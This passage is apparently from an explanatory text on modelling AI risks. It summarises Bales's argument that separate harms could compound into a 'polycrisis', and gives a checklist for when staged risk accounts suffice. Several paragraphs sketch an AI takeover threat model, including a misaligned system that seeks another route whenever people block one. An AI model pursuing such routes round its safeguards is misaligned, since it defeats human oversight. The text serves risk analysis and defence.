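A staged account usually follows one pathway at a time, but several harms could arrive together. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, considers a world in which no single country, company or AI system dominates and change is slow enough for people to follow. AI still causes many separate harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. Bales argues that together these could do much more damage than they would separately, even combined, mainly by weakening society's ability to respond.

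Inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong. Rich and powerful people might do little because they can buy protection, such as care at a private hospital when an accident closes the public one. Dealing with one harm also uses up the people and money needed for another, as happened in British hospitals at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

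Suppose a national emergency team can handle ten serious computer incidents a month. AI-enabled attacks cause eight a month, and accidents involving AI cause six. The team could handle either kind alone, but together they leave four incidents a month unhandled. An analyst who studied the two pathways separately would miss this shortfall.

Bales describes three ways in which such a "polycrisis" could become an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain extreme and lasting power, people could gradually lose control to AI systems, or an AI could take over more easily because society was too disorganised to resist. The last possibility connects the slow scenarios to the sudden ones, because earlier harms might allow a takeover that would otherwise fail.

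Bales calls these pathways speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to investigate. Bales also deliberately sets aside the benefits of AI and the ways one harm might reduce another. For example, a frightening accident could lead to rules that also prevent attacks. The paper therefore gives us a reason to look for interactions between harms, but not to assume they will usually make things worse.

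### When is a staged account good enough?

A staged account is good enough for choosing between measures if a more complicated model would lead to the same choice. Building the complicated model to check would remove the advantage of using a simple one, but a few questions can help identify where the simple one is likely to fail.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can we name an event that would start the harm? | Look for thresholds, and for abilities that people are about to lose. |
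| Do the causes act mostly in one direction over the period that matters? | Use a model with feedback, such as STPA. |
| Would a route that we block stay blocked? | Study the pressures that would open another route. |
| Have we thought of most of the likely triggers? | Start from vulnerability and exposure. |
| Could people still respond if other harms happened at the same time? | Model the harms together. |

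Stages describe the mass-casualty attack well up to the release of the weapon, which is a clear trigger. An attacker may switch to a different AI model, but still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and release it. If the response depends on hospitals, the last of these questions also has to be answered.

The blackout scenario also has a trigger, but a rare cold spell is only one of many conditions that could expose the fault. A company that prepared only for cold weather would still be vulnerable to the others, so it makes more sense to start with the company's dependence on one AI model. In a takeover, the misaligned system might look for another route whenever people blocked one. A staged account can still show which safeguards the system would have to defeat, but not the order in which it would try them.

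Gradual disempowerment fails at least the first three questions. It needs no trigger, dependence on AI leads to more dependence, and competitors can replace any company that holds back. Dividing it into stages may still help explain it to newcomers, but the stages would be a poor guide to what to do about it.

In doubtful cases, an analyst can add a rough version of the missing feature and see whether the recommendation changes. For the emergency team, studying attacks and accidents together changes the recommendation from hiring nobody to hiring more people. If the hospital found that resignations raised its risk by the same proportion whichever safeguard it improved, it could keep using the simple diagram to choose between safeguards, but it would need the fuller model to decide how much to spend on them.
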